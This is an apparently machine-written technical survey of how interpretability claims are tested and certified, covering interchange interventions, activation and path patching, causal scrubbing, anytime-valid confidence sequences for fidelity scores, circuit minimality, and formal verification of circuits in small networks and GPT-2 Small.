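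The carry's 0.92 after the second MLP looks too high. A swap along one direction shifts the final weighted sum by some amount, and exchanging base and source shifts it by the opposite amount. In half of the pairs, the input bit differs as well as the carry, so both numbers have the same output bit and the specification predicts that both swaps flip it. Opposite shifts can't do that, so at least one of the two must fail. This limits the score to about 0.75. (The argument ignores any rescaling before the sum, which should make little difference.)

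The networks may still have a carry variable, and perhaps the authors scored some of the tests in a way that the paper doesn't describe. But the controls are needed to distinguish a real finding from a search that merely succeeded, so someone should repeat them before anyone relies on the result.

Long carries are another weak point. Only two 16-bit numbers, 0111111111111111 and 1111111111111111, produce a carry into the top bit. Every pair that tests this carry includes one of them, so the held-out pairs are hardly new. At 24 bits, a random pool of 50,000 has about a 0.6% chance of containing any such number. Unless the experimenters added some, neither the perfect test accuracy nor the carry's score of 0.95 covers the longest carries.

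#### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rebuild a set of activations from a few "features" in a large dictionary. It learns these features without labels. Lu and colleagues trained one at the best location for each variable, with 1,024 features, of which eight could be active at a time. They then looked for the feature that best matched the variable.

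| Variable | Correlation with best feature | Accuracy of the feature as a classifier | Cosine with the direction from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bprev | 0.94 | 97% | 0.87 |
| Cin | 0.93 | 96% | 0.83 |
| Yout | 0.96 | 98% | 0.91 |

The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and close to 0 for most random pairs in 128 dimensions. Lu and colleagues describe values above 0.83 as nearly parallel, although a cosine of 0.83 is an angle of 34°. The agreement is far better than chance, which is evidence that the directions are not just a product of the search. But the check is only partly independent, because the search determined where to look and the researchers picked the best of 1,024 features. They acknowledge that the causal evidence comes only from the swaps.

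#### What changed during training

Lu and colleagues repeated the search at 500 points during training. At 16 bits, the lowest of the three scores stayed between 0.50 and 0.56 for the first 12,500 steps, long after the network had memorised its training numbers. The variables then appeared one after another. Their rises were centred on step 14,500 for the retrieved bit, 16,000 for the carry and 17,200 for the output. Accuracy on new numbers rose over the same period.

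This is more informative than a general statistic such as the overall size of the weights, which had been shrinking gradually since about step 5,000. It suggests that learning to handle new numbers and acquiring the specified variables were the same event, or at least closely linked. However, the search covered only the places where each variable ended up, so it would have missed a variable that started out somewhere else.

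#### How far the result reaches

The task is small, with three symbols and one short algorithm, and each variable is a single bit that can be represented along one direction. Lu and colleagues leave open whether such clean structure exists in larger networks that perform many tasks.

Even on this task, the tests leave some of the specification unchecked. Each test swaps a variable at one position and checks the output bit there. Specifications A and B make the same predictions for all of these swaps because they differ only in how one carry depends on another. The network's design makes B unlikely, since the network produces the top bit first and, under B, would have to compute the whole chain of carries in two layers. The accuracies provide no further evidence against B.

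### What other patching methods test

Researchers use several related methods and name them inconsistently. Geiger and colleagues suggest using "activation patching" for any intervention on a network's hidden activations, and "interchange intervention" for one that replaces activations with their values from another input.

**Activation patching** in its simplest form needs no specification. The experimenter replaces a component's activations with zeros, averages, noise or values from another run, and sees whether the output changes. Using values from another run, the experimenter can measure how much of the input's effect passes through the component. Changing the input from 011 to 010 changes the top output bit from 1 to 0, which is the total effect. If we keep the input 011 and take only the component's activations from 010, any change in that bit is the indirect effect through the component.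 If the total and indirect effects are equal for all inputs, the component transmits the whole effect, though possibly in a form unrelated to a carry.

**Path patching** tests a connection between two components, a sender and a receiver. To test whether c₁ affects c₂ in the three-bit increment, the experimenter would:

1. run the base input 011 with c₁ taken from the source 010, and record the value that c₂ then has;
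2. run 011 again with c₁ back to normal and c₂ set to the recorded value.

If the network follows specification A, c₂ is still 1 in the first run, so the second run outputs 100. If it follows B, c₂ is 0 in the first run, so the second run outputs 000. The experimenter can also freeze other components during the first run to exclude routes that pass through them.

**Causal scrubbing** tests which differences between inputs don't affect a network's behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations we can replace without changing what the network does. If a place stores only the carry into the top bit, we can replace its activations on input 011 with those from 111, because the carry is 1 in both. The output should stay at 100. If it changes, the place must hold something else that affects the output, such as the top input bit.

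The full procedure does this throughout the network, replacing everything irrelevant under the hypothesis with values from random inputs, and everything else with values from random inputs that match on the relevant variable. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. Redwood Research used the procedure to study how a small language model continues repeated sequences and how another model checks whether parentheses balance.

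The procedure uses the specification only to pick inputs that should be interchangeable. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it never intervenes on the specification. A place that has no effect on the output scores 0% when we swap in a different carry, but it passes if we only swap in activations with the same carry. The full procedure would still catch the mistake if the real carry is stored somewhere that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, because it would scramble that place and make the answers wrong.

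| Method | Claim that it tests |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | This component affects the output. |
| Path patching | This component affects the output through that one. |
| Causal scrubbing | The behaviour depends only on the distinctions that the hypothesis names. |
| Interchange interventions with a specification | Changing this variable changes the output as the specification predicts. |

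### When a component has a backup

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if the behaviour continues when the experimenter disables the other components that could do the same job. When two components are redundant, each can be sufficient without being necessary.

Suppose a network computes the carry into the top bit twice, in components P and Q, and treats the carry as 1 if either is 1. On the input 011, both are 1 and the top output bit should be 1.

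| Intervention on 011 | P | Q | Top output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set P to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set Q to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either component is sufficient on its own, so someone who disabled one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Only the last row shows that the network needs at least one of them.

An interchange test of P alone has an accuracy of 50% over the 24 pairs, the same as guessing. But every failure occurs when the carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, because Q keeps it at 1. When the carry is 0 in the base and 1 in the source, P turns it on and the prediction succeeds. Aligning the carry with P and Q together gives 100%. Checking which swaps fail is therefore useful before rejecting a location.

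The same distinction matters for circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers claim produce a behaviour. The usual test is for sufficiency: it disables everything outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour remains. A circuit made of P and Q would pass, and so would P alone. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) therefore tests separately whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit and whether any of the circuit's parts are unnecessary. For two of the six published circuits in that study, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit reproduced the full model.

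## How many interventions a claim needs

Lu and colleagues scored each rotation on 1,000 held-out pairs of inputs. If the swaps for 960 of those pairs match the specification, the score is 0.96, but another 1,000 pairs would give a slightly different score. The Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.946 to 0.971 for the accuracy over all the pairs they could have drawn. A threshold of 0.95 falls inside that interval, so the test would not show whether the network meets it.

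*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a way to set such limits on a score even if the experimenter watches the results come in or aims later tests at suspected failures.

### What the score is an average of

Each run of a test combines an input drawn from a distribution D with an intervention drawn from a distribution Π. Let Y be 1 if the network and the simpler model disagree on that run and 0 if they agree. The claim is about the average of Y over all the runs that D and Π could produce. Asiaee calls this average the risk, R, and defines fidelity as F = 1 − R. When the interventions swap internal states, F is the interchange intervention accuracy.

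Changing either distribution changes the claim. A network that follows specification A scores 75% against B over one set of interventions and 50% over another. Both scores are exact, so more runs would not make them agree. A report of a score therefore has to state D and Π.

### Fixing the number of runs in advance

Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of independent runs that is always enough. To be within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, it requires

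n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. Then ln 40 = 3.689 and 2ε² = 0.005, so n must be at least 737.8, or 738 runs. A half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445 runs. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, although it affects how much compute each run needs.

Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the least favourable case, in which half the runs agree and half disagree, so it requires more runs than necessary when nearly all of them agree. If 738 runs produce no disagreements, the inequality gives an upper bound of 5% on the risk of disagreement, while the Clopper–Pearson method gives 0.5%.

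### Why repeated looks break the guarantee

The figure of 738 applies when the experimenter checks the results only once, after the last run. People often check after 100 runs, then after 500, and stop when the result is good enough. Each extra check makes them more likely to mistake a lucky streak for a real result.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) shows how quickly the chance of a false positive grows when doctors comparing two equally good treatments test the data repeatedly as results come in. If each test uses the 5% significance level, the chance is 5% with one look at the data, 14% with five equally spaced looks, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain. For ten looks, Pocock recommends requiring significance at about the 1% level each time, but this works only if the investigators fix the number of looks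 beforehand.

A confidence sequence removes that restriction. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all simultaneously contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. The experimenter can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

Asiaee's simplest sequence spreads the permitted error over all possible looks. The look after run n gets 6δ/(π²n²), and these amounts add up to δ. The price is a wider interval:

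| Method, at 95% confidence | Half-width after 738 runs |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one planned look | 0.050 |
| Asiaee's simplest sequence | 0.109 |
| A formula from Howard and colleagues, scaled to scores from 0 to 1 | 0.076 |

Asiaee's simplest sequence needs 4,172 runs to reach a half-width of 0.05.

### Betting against a candidate value

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct much narrower sequences. Suppose we want to rule out a risk of 10%. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on every run. After each run, the gambler's capital is multiplied by

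1 + λ(Y − 0.1),

where λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the run. If the risk really is 10%, Y − 0.1 averages zero, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital *ever* reaches 20 to 1 in 20. If it does reach 20, we can rule out a risk of 10% with 95% confidence, however often we looked. Playing the same game against every other candidate value leaves a set of values that we can't yet rule out, and this set is the confidence interval.

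Asiaee limits λ to between −½ and ½. At λ = −½, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55. 62 agreements in a row would be enough, since 1.05⁶² is just over 20. Asiaee's betting rule starts from a bet of zero and takes a few runs to reach the limit, which raises the minimum to 64. The simplest sequence needs 889 runs to rule out the same risk, even if every run agrees.

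(An experimenter who fixed the number of runs in advance would need only 29 agreements, because 0.9²⁹ is less than 0.05. The freedom to stop at any time still has a price.)

To check the guarantee, Asiaee repeated an experiment 500 times, looked at the interval every ten runs, and stopped as soon as it excluded a value chosen beforehand. The 95% betting intervals contained the true risk in 96.6% of the experiments. The simplest sequence contained it every time, so its intervals were wider than necessary.

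### Compressed networks for reading digits

Asiaee applied these methods to a network that classifies MNIST images with over 98% accuracy. Its second hidden layer has 512 units. Four compression methods reduced this layer to 64, 128 or 256 units:

- "hard" pruning, which sets units to zero and removes their outgoing weights
- "soft" compression, which merges units using learned formulas
- removing the units whose activations vary least
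- removing units at random

In each test, Asiaee drew two images. For each remaining coordinate of the layer, with probability p, he replaced the value from one image's run with the value from the other's. He made the corresponding replacements in the original network and checked whether the two networks predicted the same digit.

At p = 0.5, no compressed network came close to a fidelity of 0.90. The best scored 0.689. At p = 0.1, several passed. For the 256-unit versions, the results were:

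| Compression | Fidelity, p = 0.5 | Fidelity, p = 0.1 | Runs to establish F ≥ 0.90 at p = 0.1, betting | Same, simplest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-varying units removed | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Soft | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

Whether a network "has a fidelity of at least 0.90" therefore depends on p. With 256 coordinates, p = 0.1 swaps about 26 of them on average and p = 0.5 swaps 128. The test is also easier to pass at p = 0.1. If swapping 26 coordinates rarely changes the original network's prediction, a high score mostly shows that the two networks agree on ordinary images. Reporting how often the swap changed the original network's prediction would help.

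The 64 runs are the minimum under the betting rule, so the compressed network must have agreed with the original on all of them. Comparing the original network with itself also takes 64. A network with a true fidelity of 0.99 has about a 53% chance of agreeing on all 64 runs, so a second attempt could easily take longer. The number of runs needed also rises sharply for a network close to the threshold. The soft version with 64 units had a fidelity of 0.929 and needed 1,813 runs with betting, while the simplest sequence was still inconclusive after 10,000.

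Hard pruning scored about 0.10 at p = 0.5 for all three sizes, the same as guessing among ten digits. Even with 384 of the 512 units left and p = 0.1, it scored 0.101, whereas removing the same number of units at random scored 0.988. This gap seems more likely to come from a fault in how the hard-pruned networks were built or aligned than from a real difference between the two ways of removing units. Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, so they would not reveal such a fault.

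The choice of disagreement measure also affects the fidelity estimate. Asiaee compared the share of differing predictions with a measure based on the networks' full output probabilities. The two measures' intervals overlapped for p up to 0.2 but not at p = 0.5, where one gave a fidelity of 0.674 and the other 0.578.

### Aiming tests at suspected failures

An experimenter who suspects that a network mishandles long carries will want to test them more often than they occur by chance. Suppose 1% of the swaps under the stated distribution involve a long carry, and that these all fail while every other swap succeeds, so the true risk is 1%. If the experimenter draws half the tests from the stated distribution and uses only long carries for the other half, 50.5% of the tests will fail.

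Importance weighting corrects for this. Each result gets a weight equal to the probability of its intervention under the stated distribution divided by its probability under the distribution the experimenter actually used:

- for a long carry, 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02
- for any other swap, 0.99/0.495 = 2

The weighted failure rate is 0.505 × 0.0198 = 0.01, which is the true risk. The experimenter can change the aim as results arrive, as long as each choice comes before the result it affects.

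If a share α of the tests is aimed and the rest are drawn from the stated distribution, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). In Asiaee's simplest sequence, the interval widens by that factor. At α = 0.3 the factor is 1.43, so reaching the same width takes about twice as many runs. Betting sequences can avoid most of this widening if the weighted results vary little. In the long-carry example, the variance of the weighted results is about a hundredth of what ordinary sampling would give.

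The MNIST experiments were less favourable. Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with a scheme that, after every 100 runs, shifted its tests towards coordinates involved in earlier failures. The table gives the median number of runs over five attempts:

| Task | Ordinary sampling | Aimed at past failures |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a fidelity of about 0.92 is at least 0.90 | 1,217 | 3,800 |
| Show that a fidelity of about 0.55 is below 0.70 | 88 | 118 |

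Asiaee concludes that aiming is more useful for finding failures than for certifying a high score. Aiming did take fewer interventions in the second task, but ordinary sampling still had the lower median. About 45% of the swaps failed in that task, so failures were easy to find without aiming. A network with rare failures concentrated in one kind of swap would test Asiaee's conclusion better.

### Correcting for many candidates

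A 95% interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value. With twenty independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses can reach about 64%. The highest-scoring candidate is also more likely than the others to have a score inflated by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the candidates, so each of twenty gets 0.25% instead of 5%. The number of runs needed per candidate grows slowly with the number of candidates, because δ enters Hoeffding's formula through a logarithm. For a half-width of 0.05, one candidate needs 738 runs, twenty need 1,337 each, and a thousand need 2,120 each.

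For large searches, an experimenter may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the accepted candidates. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives a procedure that works directly with quantities such as the gambler's capital. To keep this rate at or below 5%, the experimenter can accept k out of K candidates if each of the k has a capital of at least K/(0.05k). The guarantee holds even if the candidates' results depend on one another, as they do when every candidate is part of the same network.

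Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, used this procedure on 89 features from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and accepted six as necessary for a task. With six accepted, each feature required capital of 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. A Bonferroni correction would require 1,780.

### Choosing among circuits in GPT-2 Small

Khera, like Asiaee, used indirect object identification. The model has to complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups.

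Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads by activation patching. The model runs on a corrupted prompt, while the chosen heads take their activations from a clean one. The behaviour score measures how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one, and recovery is the share of the score lost to corruption that the patch restores. If the score is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2.8 after patching, recovery is 3.8/4 = 0.95. Recovery is clipped to the range 0 to 1.

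| Heads | Average recovery | Runs to establish 0.90, betting | Runs to establish 0.95, betting | Runs to establish 0.90, simplest sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 | over 2,000 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 | over 2,000 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 | 1,973 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 | 1,954 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 | 1,875 |

After 2,000 runs, the betting intervals extend about 0.005 on either side of these averages. The intervals for 9, 11 and 13 heads overlap almost completely, so the scores are no basis for preferring one of these circuits. The 7-head circuit appears to be worse than the 13-head one, but only by about 0.013. Testing two circuits on the same prompts and computing an interval for the difference is more precise than comparing separate intervals. For two of the compressed MNIST networks, which differed by 0.033, the betting interval for the difference had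 a half-width of 0.016 and excluded zero, while the interval from the simplest sequence had a half-width of 0.067 and included zero.

The 3-head circuit's smaller size and nearly equal score don't by themselves justify picking it. Its heads are "name movers", which copy the answer to the output. Their activations from the clean run already contain the results of every earlier step, including the one that works out which name to copy, so restoring them would recover the behaviour whatever those steps were.

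A circuit can score clearly higher than another and still be the worse one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by four search methods. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, then tested its answers on 100 others. The higher-scoring circuit gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

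With so few prompts, chance probably accounts for some of these reversals. But it is a poor explanation for the results when the team edited a known circuit for comparing years and scored each variant by replacing everything outside it with zeros. The higher-scoring variant was worse in 53.4% of pairs, by an average of 25.5 percentage points. When the replacement values came from other prompts, it was worse in 4.4% of pairs.

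An interval for a circuit's score treats the circuit as fixed, so it omits uncertainty from the search that found the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran a search on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. On average, only 56% of the connections that appeared in either of two resulting circuits appeared in both. They tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 80% for calling a circuit stable. As with rotations, a circuit should be scored on separate runs from those used to select it.

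Asiaee states that his method solves only the estimation problem. It bounds a chosen score under chosen distributions but doesn't show whether that score reflects the network's real causal structure. In the three-bit increment, for example, swaps of the carry c₂ can't distinguish specification A from B, so more swaps would narrow the interval around 100% without giving any evidence about which specification is right.

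## Proving agreement for every input in a region

A confidence interval leaves room for rare failures, no matter how many tests a network passes. A neural-network verifier is a program that can rule out such failures because it covers a whole region of inputs at once, including untested ones.

### What a verifier does

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines a verification query as a network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier searches for a permitted input that leads to a forbidden output. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every permitted input. The verifier may also run out of time before it establishes either result.

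A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show how this works. (ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0.) Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that two such neurons can compute the exclusive-or of two bits, b and c:

- h₁ = ReLU(b − c)
- h₂ = ReLU(c − b)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose any value from 0.7 to 1 can stand for a 1. When the inputs b and c both stand for 1, the output y should stand for 0, so we want to prove that y stays below 0.5. The permitted inputs are all b and c from 0.7 to 1, and the forbidden outputs are all y of 0.5 or more.

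The simplest method passes intervals through the network:

1. b − c and c − b each lie between −0.3 and 0.3.
2. h₁ and h₂ therefore each lie between 0 and 0.3.
3. y therefore lies between 0 and 0.6.

This doesn't prove agreement, because the interval for y includes forbidden values. The true value of y never exceeds 0.3, since h₁ and h₂ are never positive together, but separate intervals for the two can't express that.

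Linear bounds keep track of how h₁ and h₂ depend on b and c. For any z between −0.3 and 0.3, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5z + 0.15, so h₁ ≤ 0.5(b − c) + 0.15 and h₂ ≤ 0.5(c − b) + 0.15. When we add the two bounds, b and c cancel and leave y ≤ 0.3, which proves the property.

Splitting into cases also gives an exact answer. If b is at least c, then h₂ is 0 and y = b − c, which is at most 0.3. If b is smaller, the same argument applies with b and c swapped. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of "on" and "off", and the general problem is NP-complete. Current verifiers therefore compute linear bounds first and split into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. Hadad and colleagues use one such verifier, α,β-CROWN, and report that these tools can handle some image models with a million parameters, while transformers remain difficult.

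### Putting the network and the circuit in one query

A verifier expects a single network, but a claim about a circuit compares two: the full network and the circuit alone. Hadad and colleagues join them. They copy the circuit, fix everything outside it in the copy to constant values, and feed the same input to the copy and the full network. The forbidden outputs are those in which the two differ by more than a tolerance δ. If the verifier finds no such output, then

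|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region.

They call this an input-robust circuit. The region usually consists of all inputs within a small distance ε of a few reference inputs.

In the exclusive-or network, one circuit keeps h₁ and fixes h₂ at 0. If b is between 0.7 and 1 and c is between 0 and 0.3, h₂ is always 0 in the full network too, so the circuit and network agree exactly. The proof would be the same whether we labelled h₁ "exclusive-or", "b is larger than c" or "b is 1". The "exclusive-or" label is wrong because at b = 0 and c = 1, the circuit outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. The proof doesn't cover that input because it is outside the region.

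Replacing the constants outside the circuit with other values might change the result. A patching-robust circuit has to agree with the network on each reference input, whichever input in the region supplies the activations outside the circuit. To check this, Hadad and colleagues give the joined network two inputs. The full network runs on z, and the circuit runs on the reference input x with its outside activations copied from the run on z. Our one-neuron circuit fails if x is (1, 0) and the region includes (0, 1), because h₂ can then be 1, which makes the output 2.

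This is an interchange intervention with x as the base and z as the source, and the proof covers every source in the region. But it only requires the output to stay the same, while a specification also predicts how the output should change. The same kind of query could express predicted changes, but Hadad and colleagues don't test any.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

The full network always agrees with itself, so a proof about a circuit is informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four ways for a circuit to be minimal. Their example has two input bits, p and q, and six components whose values are combined by XOR:

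- v₁ = q
- v₂ = v₃ = p
- v₄ = v₅ = p XOR q
- v₆ = q XOR q, which is always 0

The duplicates cancel, so the output is q. A circuit counts as faithful if it also gives q on all four inputs.

| Kind | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
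| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

(For the first row, the original example is v₁ to v₅. But removing any one of those five breaks the circuit, so it also meets the second requirement.)

The last two circuits share no components. One copies q directly, while the other recovers it from p and p XOR q. Both proofs of faithfulness are correct, so even circuits that satisfy a strong form of minimality can give incompatible accounts of how the network computes its answer.

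The usual way to find a small circuit is a greedy search. It starts with the full network, tries removing each component in turn, and keeps the removal if the circuit stays faithful. If the search works backwards from v₆, it removes only v₆, because every other single removal changes the output. It therefore returns a circuit of five components, although one component would be enough.

The search gets stuck because faithfulness in this example isn't monotone. A check is monotone if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. Here v₁ passes alone but fails when v₂ is added. With a monotone check, one pass of the greedy search always finds a subset-minimal circuit. If the result contained a smaller faithful circuit, it would also contain some component outside that circuit. When the search tried to remove that component, the remaining circuit would still have contained the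 smaller one, so it would have passed and the search would have removed the component.

Hadad and colleagues prove that their check is monotone if it requires both kinds of robustness and uses a region for the outside activations at least as large as the region for the inputs. The proof also assumes that any mixture of activations taken from different inputs in the larger region could be produced by a single input there.

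A network with several layers can hardly meet that last condition. Suppose a second-layer neuron has different values on inputs z and z′, and we combine its value on z′ with every other activation on z. No single input can produce this mixture, because the first layer's values on z determine the neuron's value. The condition therefore holds only if everything after the first layer, including the output, is constant over the region. The theorem does not guarantee that the greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit in the networks used in the experiments.

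The team also has a method for estimating the smallest possible size of a faithful circuit. It collects small groups of components whose removal breaks the full network, then finds the smallest set that includes at least one member of every group. If the check is monotone, no faithful circuit can be smaller than this set. On 50 MNIST images, none of the circuits found was smaller, and some matched the bound exactly, which is encouraging.

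### The price of a proof

Hadad and colleagues ran the greedy search on four image models, one each for MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs), GTSRB (traffic signs) and TaxiNet (runway images from which the model estimates a number used to steer an aircraft). One version of the search checked faithfulness on sampled images, usually three at a time. The other used the verifier to try to prove faithfulness for every image in a region around those samples.

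| Model | Components | Sampled: size | Sampled: time | Sampled: robust | Proved: size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 0.3 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 0.2 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 0.1 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits are robust by design, because the search accepts a removal only with a proof. The sampled circuits often fail, but fixing them takes few extra neurons, about three for MNIST. The proof takes about 2,000 times as long as sampling, even for a network with only 10,479 parameters and 95.2% accuracy.

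The sampled version is also a weak baseline, since it tests only unaltered images. A search that also tried random or deliberately chosen alterations would probably find many of the failures with much less computation than a proof.

The regions are small. For MNIST, each pixel can change by at most 0.01. At a limit of 0.05, none of the sampled circuits was robust, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons, so they explain very little.

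The definition of agreement matters just as much. For MNIST, the main test requires the circuit's score for the correct digit to be within 2.0 of the network's. It puts no limit on the other nine scores, so a circuit can pass and still predict a different digit. Requiring all ten scores to be within 4.0 raised the average size of the proved circuits to 28.1 neurons.

Proofs of patching robustness gave similar results. On MNIST, only 58% of the circuits found by setting neurons outside the circuit to zero were robust, and 56% of those found by setting them to average values. The circuits found with proofs were smaller, at 17 neurons compared with 20 and 19 respectively. On CIFAR-10, however, the circuits found with proofs kept 66 of the 72 filters, and each took an hour and a half to find.

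### Attention heads and a rebuilt GPT-2

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention rather than outputs. An attention head gives earlier positions weights that add up to 1. The researchers ask, for example, whether the position with the largest weight stays the same under every small change to the input vectors.

Such proofs are easier because the weights must sum to 1. Suppose the bounds for three weights are 0.45 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.45, and 0.2 to 0.4. Taken separately, these bounds allow the first two weights to tie at 0.45. But the first and third add up to at least 0.65, so the second can't exceed 0.35 and the first is always the largest.

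They applied this to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had labelled "duplicate-token heads", meaning that they attend to an earlier occurrence of the same word. They tested 60 prompts, allowing each number to change by up to 0.0005. The proof succeeded on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other.

On the unaltered prompts, the first head already showed the expected pattern 60 times out of 60 and the second only 36 times, so Zhang and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they describe this gap as invisible to someone who inspects single inputs. A failed proof can also mean the bounds were too loose.

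These regions contain no other sentences, so the proofs cover vectors that no text produces. By the team's calibration, even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token (a word or word piece) for another. For a smaller model, BERT-tiny, the team also built regions that span five paraphrases of a sentence, which is closer to what a user would care about.

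The "certified" results for deeper layers are not proven. The method approximates the earlier layers by a linear function and needs a limit on the approximation error, which the team estimates from samples and multiplies by 1.5 or 2 as a safety margin. A search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none, but the true error could still exceed the estimated limit.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) changes the network so that a solver can handle it. The network's task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with components that are easier to analyse, removed its normalisation layers, and replaced the attention heads of interest with short, readable programs. The resulting circuit has three connections: from the input embedding to an MLP, from the MLP to a program head, and from that head to the output.

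Somani verified four properties over 1,280 fixed prompts:

- The circuit makes the same choice as a reference program.
- Differences that are irrelevant to the task don't change the choice.
- Each connection is necessary on at least some prompts.
- No change of up to 0.01 in each of the final activations alters the choice.

Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would establish the first property, but the last one covers infinitely many cases. A simple formula can check it because the output scores are weighted sums of the final activations. If each activation changes by at most ε, the gap between the two scores shrinks by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. For example, if the gap is 3 and the sum is 150, the choice cannot change while ε is below 3/150 = 0.02. The smallest such limit over the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515.

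The readable description of the attention head is correct here because Somani installed the program there. The network may still not use it. In an earlier experiment with a small model, further training restored performance by routing around the installed program. Somani therefore froze everything else in the large model so that training could not create a new bypass, although an existing one could remain.

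Somani states that the verification applies to this rebuilt model, not the original. The approach also doesn't transfer easily. Choosing the right closing bracket needs much the same algorithm, but the only circuit that gave exact results on that task kept all 144 attention heads.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The verifiers above need no explanation of how the network works, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use one in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy over all inputs.

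Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models have one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%. They found that the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention.

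The network has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so running them all is feasible. A shorter proof needs only roughly 64³ cases. Because attention takes a weighted average, if the network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. Even shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number being attended to.

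| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, without the averaging trick below | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure the proof assumes. Running every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores to measure for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. In general, proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter but gave weaker bounds.

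Gross and colleagues assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most, whereas patching replaces it with zeros or averages. A proof therefore has to keep the worst case from becoming unrealistically bad, and knowledge of the mechanism helps with this.

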